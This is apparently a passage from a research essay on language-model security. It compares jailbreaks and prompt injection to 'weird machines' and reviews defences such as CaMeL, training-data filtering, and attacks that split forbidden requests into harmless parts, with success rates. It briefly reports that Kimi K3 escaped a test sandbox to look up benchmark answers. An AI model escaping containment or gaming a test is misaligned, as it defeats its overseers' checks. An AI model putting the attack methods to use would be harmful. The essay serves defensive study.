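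In CaMeL, the origin of a piece of text determines what the text can do, whatever it contains, much as a cell's position in the flat array of Dullien's secret-keeping server determined what the cell meant. The argument for CaMeL's security therefore covers every email an attacker could write and doesn't depend on the quarantined model behaving well, which is a guarantee that neither training nor a classifier offers.

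Such a guarantee still depends on the interpreter and the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python keeps features that make it hard to prove where information can flow, such as variables whose type can change as the program runs. A policy may also leave something out. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a security gate that checked the destination of each message by looking at fields with names such as "recipient". The email tool in a standard benchmark called its field "recipients" and had other fields for copies, so the gate missed them. The gate was in the part of the system that was meant to be reliable, but it had the same weakness as other lists, which miss whatever they don't include.

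### How much work gets done

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated workplaces, with malicious instructions planted in what they read. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites CaMeL's main result on this benchmark as 77% of tasks solved with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a loss of seven percentage points that would be well worth accepting for a guarantee.

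Later measurements are much less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly reports that CaMeL completed 31.0% of tasks and blocked 99.3% of attacks, averaging 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as the paper's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its data policies switched on.

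All three works present rival designs, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, so CaMeL may lose fewer tasks than they report. But *The LLMbda Calculus* also gives a reason to expect a large loss. Some of the tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what the file says. A system that never lets untrusted text direct an action can't perform such a task, however good its models are, unless someone first vouches for the file. On one group of 21 tasks, another design with similar policies reduced the number completed from 15 to 8, compared with 7 for CaMeL.

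Looser designs leave the agent more useful but guarantee less. Progent, for instance, checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. *PACE* (2026) lists several related designs, including FIDES, which labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and RTBAS, which asks the user whenever its automatic checks are inconclusive.

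A low attack success rate alone doesn't show which kind of protection a system has. *The Same Zero* found in its own tests that careful wording of the agent's instructions stopped every attack, because the model refused them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 1.9% of attacks got through the same defence. One of AgentDojo's own defences stopped every attack there, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. CaMeL let no attacks through in the *SecureClaw* tests, and this result means more than a zero that rests on refusals, because the argument supporting it doesn't depend on the attacks tested.

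CaMeL has to plan before it reads anything, so it suits tasks with predictable steps better than open-ended work. In *AgentDyn* (2026), where tasks change as the agent works, the best of several defences completed 53.4% of tasks under attack, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. With extra checks on what the screen shows, the overhead reached 6.57 times. Attackers still succeeded by altering the page so that the agent took a step its plan allowed but clicked on the wrong thing.

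### Design patterns and sandboxes

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommends building agents that can do less.

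This rule restricts how actions combine. Reading a stranger's email and sending money are both allowed, but the email must not determine the payment. Ordinary software can enforce this without understanding the email or the payment, because it only needs to track which data reached which action. Filtering for forbidden text is much harder because it requires working out what the text means.

Sandboxes are an older and blunter form of the same protection. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the system. It limits the damage from any behaviour, including behaviour nobody has thought of, but it does not check what passes through its openings. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that permits email. An injected instruction can then send out confidential data in an ordinary-looking message, and only a check on where the data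 came from would stop it.

Constraints outside the model can also fail. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. A sandbox is also software, so it has its own intended machine and possibly some weird states.

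None of these designs does much about jailbreaks. CaMeL derives its program from the user's request, which it trusts, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A company can restrict a model's access to a bank account, but if the harm lies in the text of the answer, there may be no later action to block.

### Leaving the knowledge out

This view therefore needs another protection against harmful text, and the most direct one is a model that lacks the harmful information. It is also the only one of these protections that still works after a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave out the filters.

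In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They used keywords to flag documents that might relate to biological weapons. Their strictest version removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, which was 8.42% of the main training set. In a milder version, for the last phase of training, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

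They measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of harmless biology knowledge that correlates with more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a version where the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no loss.

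O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. Earlier safeguards for open models had failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the material the filter was designed to remove. Circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues' method for disrupting harmful processing inside the model, soon stopped working even when the further training used only Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing about the forbidden subject from the same articles.

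This is the best answer to composition in any of the three views. Assigning names, joining text and branching rearrange material already in the model or the prompt. If a fact is in neither, no arrangement of permitted steps will produce it except by a lucky guess, and a user who doesn't know the fact can't tell whether a guess is right.

But the user can supply the missing fact, or let the model look it up. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on a similar test. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but an attacker who combined further training with supplied passages defeated every defence the researchers tried. They note that someone who can easily find a passage could have read it without the model, which limits the damage, though a model may still understand it better than a novice would.

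### What reasoning can rebuild

Removing useful library functions didn't stop code-reuse attacks on ordinary software, because attackers could build what they needed from smaller fragments of the remaining code. Whether filtering knowledge out of a model's training data fails in the same way depends on the kind of knowledge. A model that can add but has never read a multiplication table can still work out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights. It can't use arithmetic to work out the height of a particular hill if it has never read that height. Filtering should therefore work well for facts that someone had to discover by measurement or experiment, and badly for anything that follows from general principles the model must keep.

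Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, tests the unfavourable case. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during its later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company didn't want a model that anyone can download to be better at hacking than every model before it.

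Moonshot then ran both versions on an internal test. The model gets the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit. The version with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%, so the filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, which means the filter removed about a sixth of the 57 percentage points that the new training would have added.

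Writing an exploit draws mostly on an understanding of how programs work, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells for programming. The result suggests that a developer can't remove a skill by deleting the texts that mention it by name. It doesn't show how far a thorough filter, applied from the start, could reduce hacking skill, because this filter came late. The Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training.

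The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a compatible judgement, that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on a favourable case, a factual subject with a recognisable vocabulary, and their models were small even by 2025 standards. Current models reason far better, and these experiments don't show how much of a filtered-out subject such models could reconstruct from related science.

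Filters also miss harmful text and remove harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions that early language models sometimes contained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents loses a lot of good text, while keeping them lets the passages through. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats labelling so much text accurately as the main difficulty. It proposes confining the dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training and then deleting those parameters, a method that tolerates some wrong labels.

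Even a perfect filter would hinder the people who defend against epidemics and break-ins, because they need the same knowledge as those who cause them. Moonshot defends releasing a model that can find software flaws on these grounds, arguing that open models help organisations check old software that nobody else examines. For models that a company runs on its own computers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the weakness they found. The company could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for vetted users. It would then have to control who can access a file rather than what the model might say, and ordinary software controls file access fairly well.

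## Does a language model fit the definition of a weird machine?

The three views disagree first about how seriously to take the comparison with weird machines. The more closely a language model resembles a weird machine in Dullien's sense, the more strongly the history of software security suggests that attackers will keep finding new ways to program it. Dullien wrote his definition with memory corruption in mind, and a language model fits some parts of it much better than others.

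### The parts of the definition

| Part of the definition | In Dullien's linked-list server | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended machine | A server that returns a secret to anyone with the password | An assistant that helps with permitted requests and refuses the rest |
| Program that emulates it | 66 lines of code | The weights and the software that runs them |
| Security property | Nobody gets a secret with better odds than guessing | Nobody gets a forbidden answer |
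| Weird state | A link that points one cell too far | No agreed equivalent |
| Instruction | A request to withdraw a secret | A prompt |
| Exploit | Two such requests | A jailbreak |

The general form of the definition doesn't exclude language models. It applies to finite-state machines, and Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model is equivalent to one if it can read only a limited amount of text. Such a model can have an enormous number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the number of possible texts of the maximum length has more than 19,000 digits. Developers can't have considered more than a tiny fraction of them.

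The intended machine is harder to identify. According to Dullien, people normally write the emulating program by hand, although a computer can generate it in the rare case where someone has formally specified the intended machine. A language model fits neither case, because training generates its weights automatically from examples and ratings, without a formal specification.

A language model can arguably have flaws in Dullien's sense, although critics of the analogy can object that nobody has defined what a flawless version would do. Dullien says that programmers often work from a "non-existent or highly incomplete" specification, and people still find bugs in their programs. AI companies also write rules down. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to recall a written safety policy, and Anthropic trains its classifiers from one.

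The more important difference is how easily people can tell whether a rule has been broken. Anyone can check whether the server printed the defender's secret. But Zaremba and colleagues disagreed with their own grading program in many cases about whether an answer to a reworded request broke OpenAI's policy.

A security property also has to hold against every strategy an attacker might use. Dullien's limit on the chance of stealing a secret does, because it covers any sequence of messages. OpenAI's refusal rate for its Astra model is only an average over the attacks in its tests, so a new attack could succeed every time without contradicting that rate.

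### Looking for a weird state

If a model's state is the text of the conversation so far, then every text is a sane state, because developers want the model to respond sensibly to any text. A jailbreak is then a wrong step from one sane state to another. Dullien's definition leaves out such steps, and Paykin and colleagues objected to that gap. Their definition doesn't help much here, because it compares a compiled program with its source code, and a language model has no source code that describes how it should behave.

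Alternatively, the intended machine might cover only the kinds of text that developers considered when they taught the model to refuse. A request in an unusual code would then be a weird state, since nobody decided how the model should respond to it. This is roughly what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. This use of the term is reasonable, but the boundary moves whenever a developer extends the training, and nobody can say exactly where it is.

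The best candidate for a weird state is probably a conversation that already contains part of a forbidden answer. The intended assistant would never write the first 40 tokens of such an answer, so the conversation doesn't correspond to any state of the intended machine. The model still predicts the next token as usual, and Qi and colleagues found that the Llama chat model often continued the answer. This is close to Dullien's description of a weird machine, in which normal transitions operate on an unplanned state. Qi and colleagues also used training answers that break off into a refusal. These teach the model to return to refusing, much as a weird machine halts when it reaches a sane state.

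### Input as a program

The language-theoretic security (LangSec) community has a view of input that suits language models well. According to the call for papers for its 2026 workshop, any software that processes input is an interpreter, and the inputs are its programs. The call recommends defining valid inputs exactly and making the software that reads them no more powerful than those inputs require, because "unnecessary complexity is computational power given to the attacker".

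Language model developers can hardly follow this advice, because the valid inputs are whatever people might want to write, which no exact grammar covers, and because customers are paying for a powerful interpreter.

A language model can also be as awkward to program as a weird machine. Schuurmans found this when he tried to make Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B run small programs written as prompts. Short, cryptic prompts seemed essential. The model could handle "if this, then that", but he couldn't get it to handle "if this, then that, otherwise something else" reliably. Some other models he considered didn't work at all. Newer models follow such instructions far better, so attackers today probably spend less of their effort on making a prompt run and more on getting past refusals.

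Bruce Schneier gives another reason for the comparison in a 2024 essay that Willison quotes. Phone companies once sent control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so people who could imitate the signals could make free calls. The companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier argues that nobody can do the same for a language model, because its data is supposed to affect what it does.

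*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes much the same point and adds that ordinary language also serves as policy. *False Prophets* (2026) describes earlier work that treated the model as a black-box computer running programs in natural language.

Schneier's argument, like CaMeL, concerns prompt injection more than jailbreaks. Even a perfect separation of commands from data wouldn't stop a user from giving a command that the model should refuse.

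Some security researchers use "weird machine" more broadly than Dullien does. According to Dartmouth College, people soon extended the term to ways of "reliably or probabilistically" influencing a target's state. The commentary in *Communications of the ACM* links the term to a shift from blaming the programmer's error to seeing exploitability as a property of the target. A jailbreak that works one time in five fits this broader sense, but we can conclude less from it because it doesn't distinguish an attack on a flaw from a persuasive use of a working feature.

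### Following instructions as designed

In *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing* (2018), Dullien objects to people calling something a weird machine because they have found a surprising way to compute with it while using it as designed. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, by the essayist Gwern, catalogues such discoveries, including PowerPoint animations and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Gwern leaves out most software tools because so many turn out to be programmable that it is no longer surprising.

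Dullien's objection largely applies to composed prompts. When ChatGPT assigned a name to "on inflation" and joined it to another piece of text, it did what its developers wanted. The same steps would be just as normal with a forbidden request, until the model answered it. In the linked-list server, by contrast, the bit flip changes what an ordinary request does. Sending the number 12 as a password would be useless if the server's memory were intact.

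Dullien also says that weird machines are the right framework for nearly all exploits except those that rely on side channels (information leaked through something like timing or power use) or on missing authorisation. Authorisation is missing when a program performs a legitimate operation without checking whether the user may request it. A jailbreak written in plain language looks more like missing authorisation than like memory corruption, because the model uses an ability it already has when it should have refused. Programmers repair missing authorisation by adding a check, but the check is much harder to write for a language model because it has to depend on what the request means.

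A language model also has an advantage over a processor here, because it can sometimes work out what the pieces of a request mean together. Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes hacking as ignoring the labels people put on a system and working with the parts underneath. The passwords in a computer, for example, are really bits, which "mean nothing". Dullien's server can't distinguish 12 as a leftover memory address from 12 as a password that somebody chose. But o1 decoded a request and refused it. Splitting a request into pieces therefore doesn't necessarily hide its meaning from a system that can put them back together.

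Some attacks, such as the computer-optimised strings that Qi and colleagues tested, seem to work through their effect on the model's calculations rather than through what they mean to a reader. Such a string therefore fits the description of a program for a weird machine better than a request written in ordinary English does. *False Prophets* notes that automatically generated strings of this kind can transfer between families of models.

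### The software around the model

Dullien's definition fits the software around a language model much better than the model itself. In *Research Report: AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono look at two features of AI applications: structured output, where the model writes in a fixed format that another program can read, and tool use, where the model's output causes a program to run. A company that hosts models told them that about 21.2% of its customers' requests involved structured output and 32.7% involved tools.

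A program that reads a model's structured output needs a parser to turn the text into data. Von Hippel and Miyazono say that developers usually extend these parsers bit by bit as customers ask for features, and run them alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker who can influence what the model writes may be able to make it produce malformed data that exploits a flaw in the parser. Dullien's terms all apply here, since the parser has an intended machine, malformed data can put it into a weird state, and the model's output is the attacker's program.

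Giving a language model tools adds older risks. In one known kind of attack, a prompt gets the model to write a harmful database command, and the application runs it unchanged. Accepting only a small, safe subset of the database language would prevent this. Von Hippel and Miyazono also suggest enforcing rules such as "the database tool never deletes data".

They admit that their evidence about industry practice is thin. Of the five start-up founders they surveyed, four used structured output and one had written a custom parser. They knew of only one earlier study of language models from a LangSec perspective, which suggests that in 2025 the LangSec community had barely begun to apply its ideas to AI. But their main argument doesn't depend on the survey, since flaws in parsers and databases are among the best-documented problems in software security.

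### Proofs that language models are universal computers

Several researchers have proved that language models can, under certain assumptions, carry out any computation. These proofs use the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that follows a fixed set of rules to read and rewrite symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. A universal Turing machine can run any program described on its tape. A system is Turing-complete, or computationally universal, if it can simulate any Turing machine.

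Schuurmans gave Flan-U-PaLM 540B an unlimited external memory. A simple program fetches a prompt from the memory and sends it to the model. The program then looks for assignments in the reply, stores the new values and fetches the next prompt.

The prompts imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. In state A, for example, the machine always moves one cell to the right, and it switches to state B if it read a 0 or stays in state A if it read a 1. The model only has to work out one such condition at a time. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so Schuurmans had 29 cases to check. The model got them all right when he set it to always choose its most likely output.

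This is an elegant result about a real model, but the unlimited memory is essential. Without it, the model is only a finite-state machine.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a system that needs no separate memory. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long string and writes its output at the far end, and then the reading position moves forward by one symbol, so the string itself serves as the memory. They reduced a universal Turing machine to 2,027 rules for this system, put the rules in a prompt, and confirmed that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every one correctly.

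The system is fully universal because the model can write two symbols in one step, which only 16 of the rules require. If it could write only one, the string would never grow, and the system could do no more than a computer with just enough memory to hold its input. The system also differs from an ordinary chatbot, which adds each new token directly after the text it has just read. Schuurmans and colleagues concede that their mechanism may seem peculiar.

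It would be a terrible way to attack anything. In their construction, moving the simulated machine one cell to the right takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

steps on a string of *n* symbols. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls to the model.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt works much like a program. It lists instructions for a simple machine with two tapes, such as "move left", "write 1" or "jump to another instruction if this cell contains 0". The transformer carries them out one at a time and records each step in its chain of thought, which it uses to work out what is on the tapes. A computation that takes a Turing machine *t* steps needs at most about *t* log *t* steps of reasoning.

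Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer by hand, with a vocabulary of 23 tokens, so the theorem is not about any model people use. They assume that the transformer calculates exactly and can reason for as long as it needs to. The number of digits it must track grows slowly with the length of the computation. They also simplify attention so that each step draws only on the earlier tokens with the highest score, whereas a real model mixes information from all the earlier tokens.

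Researchers disagree about how much of this holds under realistic conditions. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) cites a later proof that needs only constant precision. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) concludes that transformers with finite precision are not universal when inputs can be arbitrarily long, but that agents with separate modules for decisions, execution and memory are. Much of the disagreement may come from different set-ups. *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (2026) points out that some proofs let the transformer grow with the problem, while a real product has a fixed model and a fixed limit on the text it can read. The product's computing power then depends heavily on how the surrounding software selects which text to keep.

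### Reachable states and computing power

Even a perfect proof of universality would teach us little about security. Dullien writes in his 2018 post that "Turing-completeness says nothing about exploitability". Security depends on which states an attacker can reach by interacting with the target. He adds that universality is easy to achieve, since a single instruction that subtracts and then jumps if the result isn't zero is enough.

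The attack on his own server works whether or not its two requests could compute anything else. Conversely, JavaScript is Turing-complete, but web browsers routinely run strangers' scripts fairly safely because they limit what a script can reach.

Results on language models support the same conclusion. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that their method of generating text can make even a 4-gram model universal, though such a model is little more than a table for predicting the next word from the previous three. They also conjecture that an untrained language model with random weights is almost certainly universal. If they are right, universality can't be what makes a model dangerous, because an untrained model has no forbidden knowledge to reveal and can't hold a conversation.

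Gwern gives the best opposing argument. An attacker who can run a program inside the target can use it to work out what to do next, where a blind attack would often fail. A designer who allows universal computation also loses many automatic guarantees, for reasons connected with Rice's theorem. This argument is a good reason to keep parsers and file formats simple. But it doesn't help much with a language model, because people want the model to write and run programs, and limiting what it can compute wouldn't stop it from writing a harmful paragraph.

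### What a partial fit supports

Some lessons from software security require only that attackers can get the same result in many ways, not that the system has weird states. For example, a developer who blocks particular wordings should expect other wordings to work. Dullien's advice to limit what an attacker can reach also applies to language models, and CaMeL and the filtering of training data are examples of it.

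Dullien's pessimism applies less well to language models. He writes that if attackers have enough time to prepare, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule". His experience is with machines that keep executing instructions without being able to recognise their combined effect. A language model may be able to recognise that effect, and only experiments can show how often it does.

Dullien also argues that a program's complexity favours the attacker. This is only partly true for language models, because the ability that lets a model follow an encoded request can also help it recognise and refuse one.

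This should only partly reassure people who reject the analogy. Dullien could prove that the flat array was safe because he knew exactly which states were sane and could list the five things a bit flip might do. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, so a developer who wants a similar proof has to look for it in the ordinary software around the model, where they can specify what each tool may do and check every call against those rules.

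## Do models recognise a forbidden request built from harmless parts?

Researchers can test whether a model recognises the combined effect of a prompt's parts by giving it the same forbidden request in plain words and split into pieces. A model that judges what the pieces mean together should refuse both versions. Many models refuse the plain requests almost every time but answer a large share of the split ones.

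### The same request, whole and in pieces

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 100 forbidden requests from a standard test set, each written in four forms. The first form states the request outright. The second splits it into two parts that complete each other. For example, one sentence might mention writing a Twitter thread and another might mention inflation. The third uses three parts, each depending on the one before, and the fourth uses four parts linked by an idea that the model has to supply itself. Every version ends with the same neutral instruction to put the information together. The researchers also scattered the parts through long passages from unrelated books.

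The table gives the share of answers that did not fulfil the forbidden request, averaged over the 15 models.

| Surrounding text | Stated outright | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Splitting a request in two reduces recognition by 40 percentage points, even without any surrounding text. Splitting it further reduces recognition by at most another eight points.

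An answer counted as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the highest of five possible scores for fulfilling the request, so partial or confused answers counted as safe. None of the parts stated the whole request, but some still hinted at harm, which should have made refusing easier.

As a control, Fu and colleagues also split harmless requests in the same ways. When four parts were scattered through 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, worked out every harmless request but answered only 40% of the forbidden ones safely. The sample was presumably small, since the control's percentages are all multiples of five, but two other models showed a similar pattern.

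Fu and colleagues use the control to argue that the failures don't come from difficulty assembling the parts. That was already fairly clear, since a model can hardly fulfil a request it hasn't worked out. The control is more useful for interpreting the safe answers. It suggests that few were safe merely because the model hadn't worked out the request.

### Attacks modelled on code reuse

Some attacks borrow openly from return-oriented programming. In *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)*, Martin and Yeung (2024) replaced forbidden words with references to things the model learned in training. As a harmless example, a user might ask for a thread on the thing that central banks try to keep near two per cent. The prompt doesn't contain the word "inflation", even in pieces. This is closer to return-oriented programming than splitting a sentence is, because the attacker relies on material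 already in the target.

Martin and Yeung conclude that prompts which build a forbidden request from harmless parts are "virtually undetectable" to most prompt filters and safety training. They give a few demonstrations and no success rates, so we know the method can work but not how often. In one demonstration, a model wrote a command to delete part of a database, although its instructions ruled out such commands.

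*PRISM* (Zou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) applies the analogy to models that read images as well as text. The attack divides a forbidden request among several harmless-looking pictures and adds text that leads the model to combine them. On one set of test requests, it succeeded at least 91% of the time against three open models, 59% against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Against GPT-4o, the text alone succeeded only 18% of the time and the pictures alone 11%.

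They conclude that defences have to cover the model's whole reasoning process, because the harm is hard to detect in any single component. This is surely right about filters that check the components separately, but wider coverage doesn't help much if the check itself is weak. The best of the five defences they tried checks the model's answer, where the pieces should already be together, and it lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4o only from 59% to 43%.

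### Composition or an unfamiliar form

These attacks may succeed simply because safety training doesn't carry over to unfamiliar forms of request, such as fragments and pictures. This mismatched generalization could explain the results even if assembling the parts posed no special difficulty.

*PRISM* provides a rough test of this by comparing its composed attack with an older one that writes the whole forbidden request into a picture, leaving the model nothing to assemble. The older attack succeeded 33% of the time against GPT-4o and 30% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the composed attack's rate. Against one of the open models, it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 91% for the composed attack. A good part of the composed attack's success may therefore come from the unfamiliar form of the request. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the composed attack could adjust its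 wording after seeing how the target responded.

Fu and colleagues use a better control: their outright requests appear in the same long text and end with the same neutral instruction as the split ones. Models still gave safe answers to 95% of the outright requests at the greatest length, so neither the text nor the instruction explains their failures on split requests. But splitting a request into fragments is also unusual. A sharper test would train a model to refuse requests split in one way, then give it requests split in a very different way. If it still refused, it would have learned to judge the assembled request and not just to recognise another format.

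Training helps. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, fine-tuned two models on 1,400 examples, half of them pairs of an image and a prompt that are harmful only in combination. On a separate test of such pairs, the share of safe answers rose from 26.3% to 69.5% for one model and from 13.2% to 73.7% for the other. This fairly small amount of training removed more than half of each model's failures, but the trained models also refused 6% to 7% of harmless requests.

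Fu and colleagues had less encouraging results with two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. The share of safe answers to split requests rose from 34% to 82% in one version and 55% in the other, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4% respectively. Neither training method was designed for split requests. Because both versions refuse so many harmless prompts, their gains on split requests probably come more from general caution than from recognising the forbidden request in its parts.

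*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) shows most clearly how disguising a forbidden request differs from building it out of harmless parts. It examines a filter that first restates an encoded request in plain words. If the code only hides the request, the restatement reveals it and the filter can block it. But when the model assembles the forbidden content while carrying out another task, the restatement may describe only that task, which looks harmless. Catching this kind of request also requires working out what the task will produce.

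### The effect of capability

It isn't clear whether more capable models should be safer against attacks that build a forbidden request from harmless parts, because skill at assembling the request can help either the attacker or the model's judgement.

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, argue that capability makes models more vulnerable. Their attack teaches the model an invented code during the conversation, then uses it for both the request and the answer. As with a request built from harmless parts, the model has to reconstruct the request before it can judge it, though this isn't composition in the strict sense. Stronger models learned the harder codes and often answered, while weaker models couldn't learn them and produced nonsense.

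With up to 20 attempts per request, the attack worked on 86.3% of 320 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eleven older codes combined reached 20.9%. But success rates in the main results don't rise consistently with capability. The rate was 82.1% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and 78.1% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o was also slightly more resistant than GPT-4o mini. The claim that more capable models are more vulnerable rests mostly on a smaller comparison, with 35 requests and six attempts at each, in which the more capable model of a family had the higher peak success rate. In a sample that small, one extra success moves the rate by almost three percentage points.

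Huang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to "computational overload". The model has to decode the question, answer it and judge its safety at once, so a harder code leaves less capacity for judging. In support, they show that scores on a general knowledge test fall as the code gets harder. They contrast this explanation with mismatched generalization, but their data fit both, because harder codes are usually also less familiar.

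They also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to filter its own inputs and outputs. This lowered the attack's success rate by only ten percentage points, from 73.8%, and tripled the cost. The filter should have done better if equal capability were enough for safety, as the idea of safety-capability parity might suggest. The result also counts against the overload explanation, because the filter didn't have to answer the question and should have had capacity to spare. It may have failed because it gave a verdict without first working through the code.

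The best evidence on the other side is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), in which language models attacked other language models. The researchers tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 forbidden requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The pattern also held for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, and the researchers predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve.

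These two findings are compatible. The attackers in the second study used persuasion, role-play and rewording, so they had to outwit the target. An invented code doesn't require a clever attacker, because a simple program can generate one at random and the target does the difficult part. Being more intelligent than the attacker therefore protects a model less against codes, and probably less against composition too, than against persuasion.

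Fu and colleagues tested composition, and their results let us compare models within the same family. The table shows the share of safe answers, averaged over the three ways of splitting a request.

| Model | Parts alone | Parts in 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 40% |
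| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% |

When the parts appear alone, the newer or larger model in a family usually does better, which fits the optimistic prediction, though GPT-4.1 is the exception. In long texts the order often reverses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores well below the smaller Haiku, gpt-oss-120b below gpt-oss-20b, and both Gemini 3 models below Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models may be better at finding the scattered parts and writing an answer complete enough for the judge's top score, in which case the weaker ones look safer than they are. Gemini 3 Flash also had trouble with long texts in general, since it gave safe answers to only 55% of requests stated outright at that length.

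The differences between companies' models are larger than most differences within a model family. When given only the parts, the small gpt-oss-20b gave safe answers 54 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model. This suggests that what a developer trains a model to refuse matters more than how capable the model is. Panfilov and colleagues similarly found that four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores would predict, apparently because of heavy safety training.

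Varying how long a single model reasons is a cleaner way to study capability. When Fu and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of safe answers rose from 72% to 92% when the prompt contained only the parts, and from 12% to 63% when the parts were embedded in 64,000 tokens of text. The gains were largest for requests split in ways that took the most inference to reassemble. This is the strongest support in these experiments for the idea that a model able to assemble a request can also judge it if it reasons for long enough. However, more than a third of the answers in long texts were still unsafe at the highest setting.

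The researchers also sorted the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b by type of failure, using requests whose parts were scattered through 16,000 tokens. At low effort, the model assembled the request without recognising it as harmful in 72.7% of cases. At high effort, this fell to 13.0%. Cases in which the model complied but added a warning fell less sharply, from 20.3% to 10.0%, so they made up a larger share of the remaining failures. More reasoning evidently helps a model notice harm more than it helps the model act on what it notices. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a reasoning model correctly identifies a risk, then thinks of an innocent purpose for the request and complies. Yong and Bach found models making the same kind of excuse when answering plainly worded requests.

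### Signals of harm inside the model

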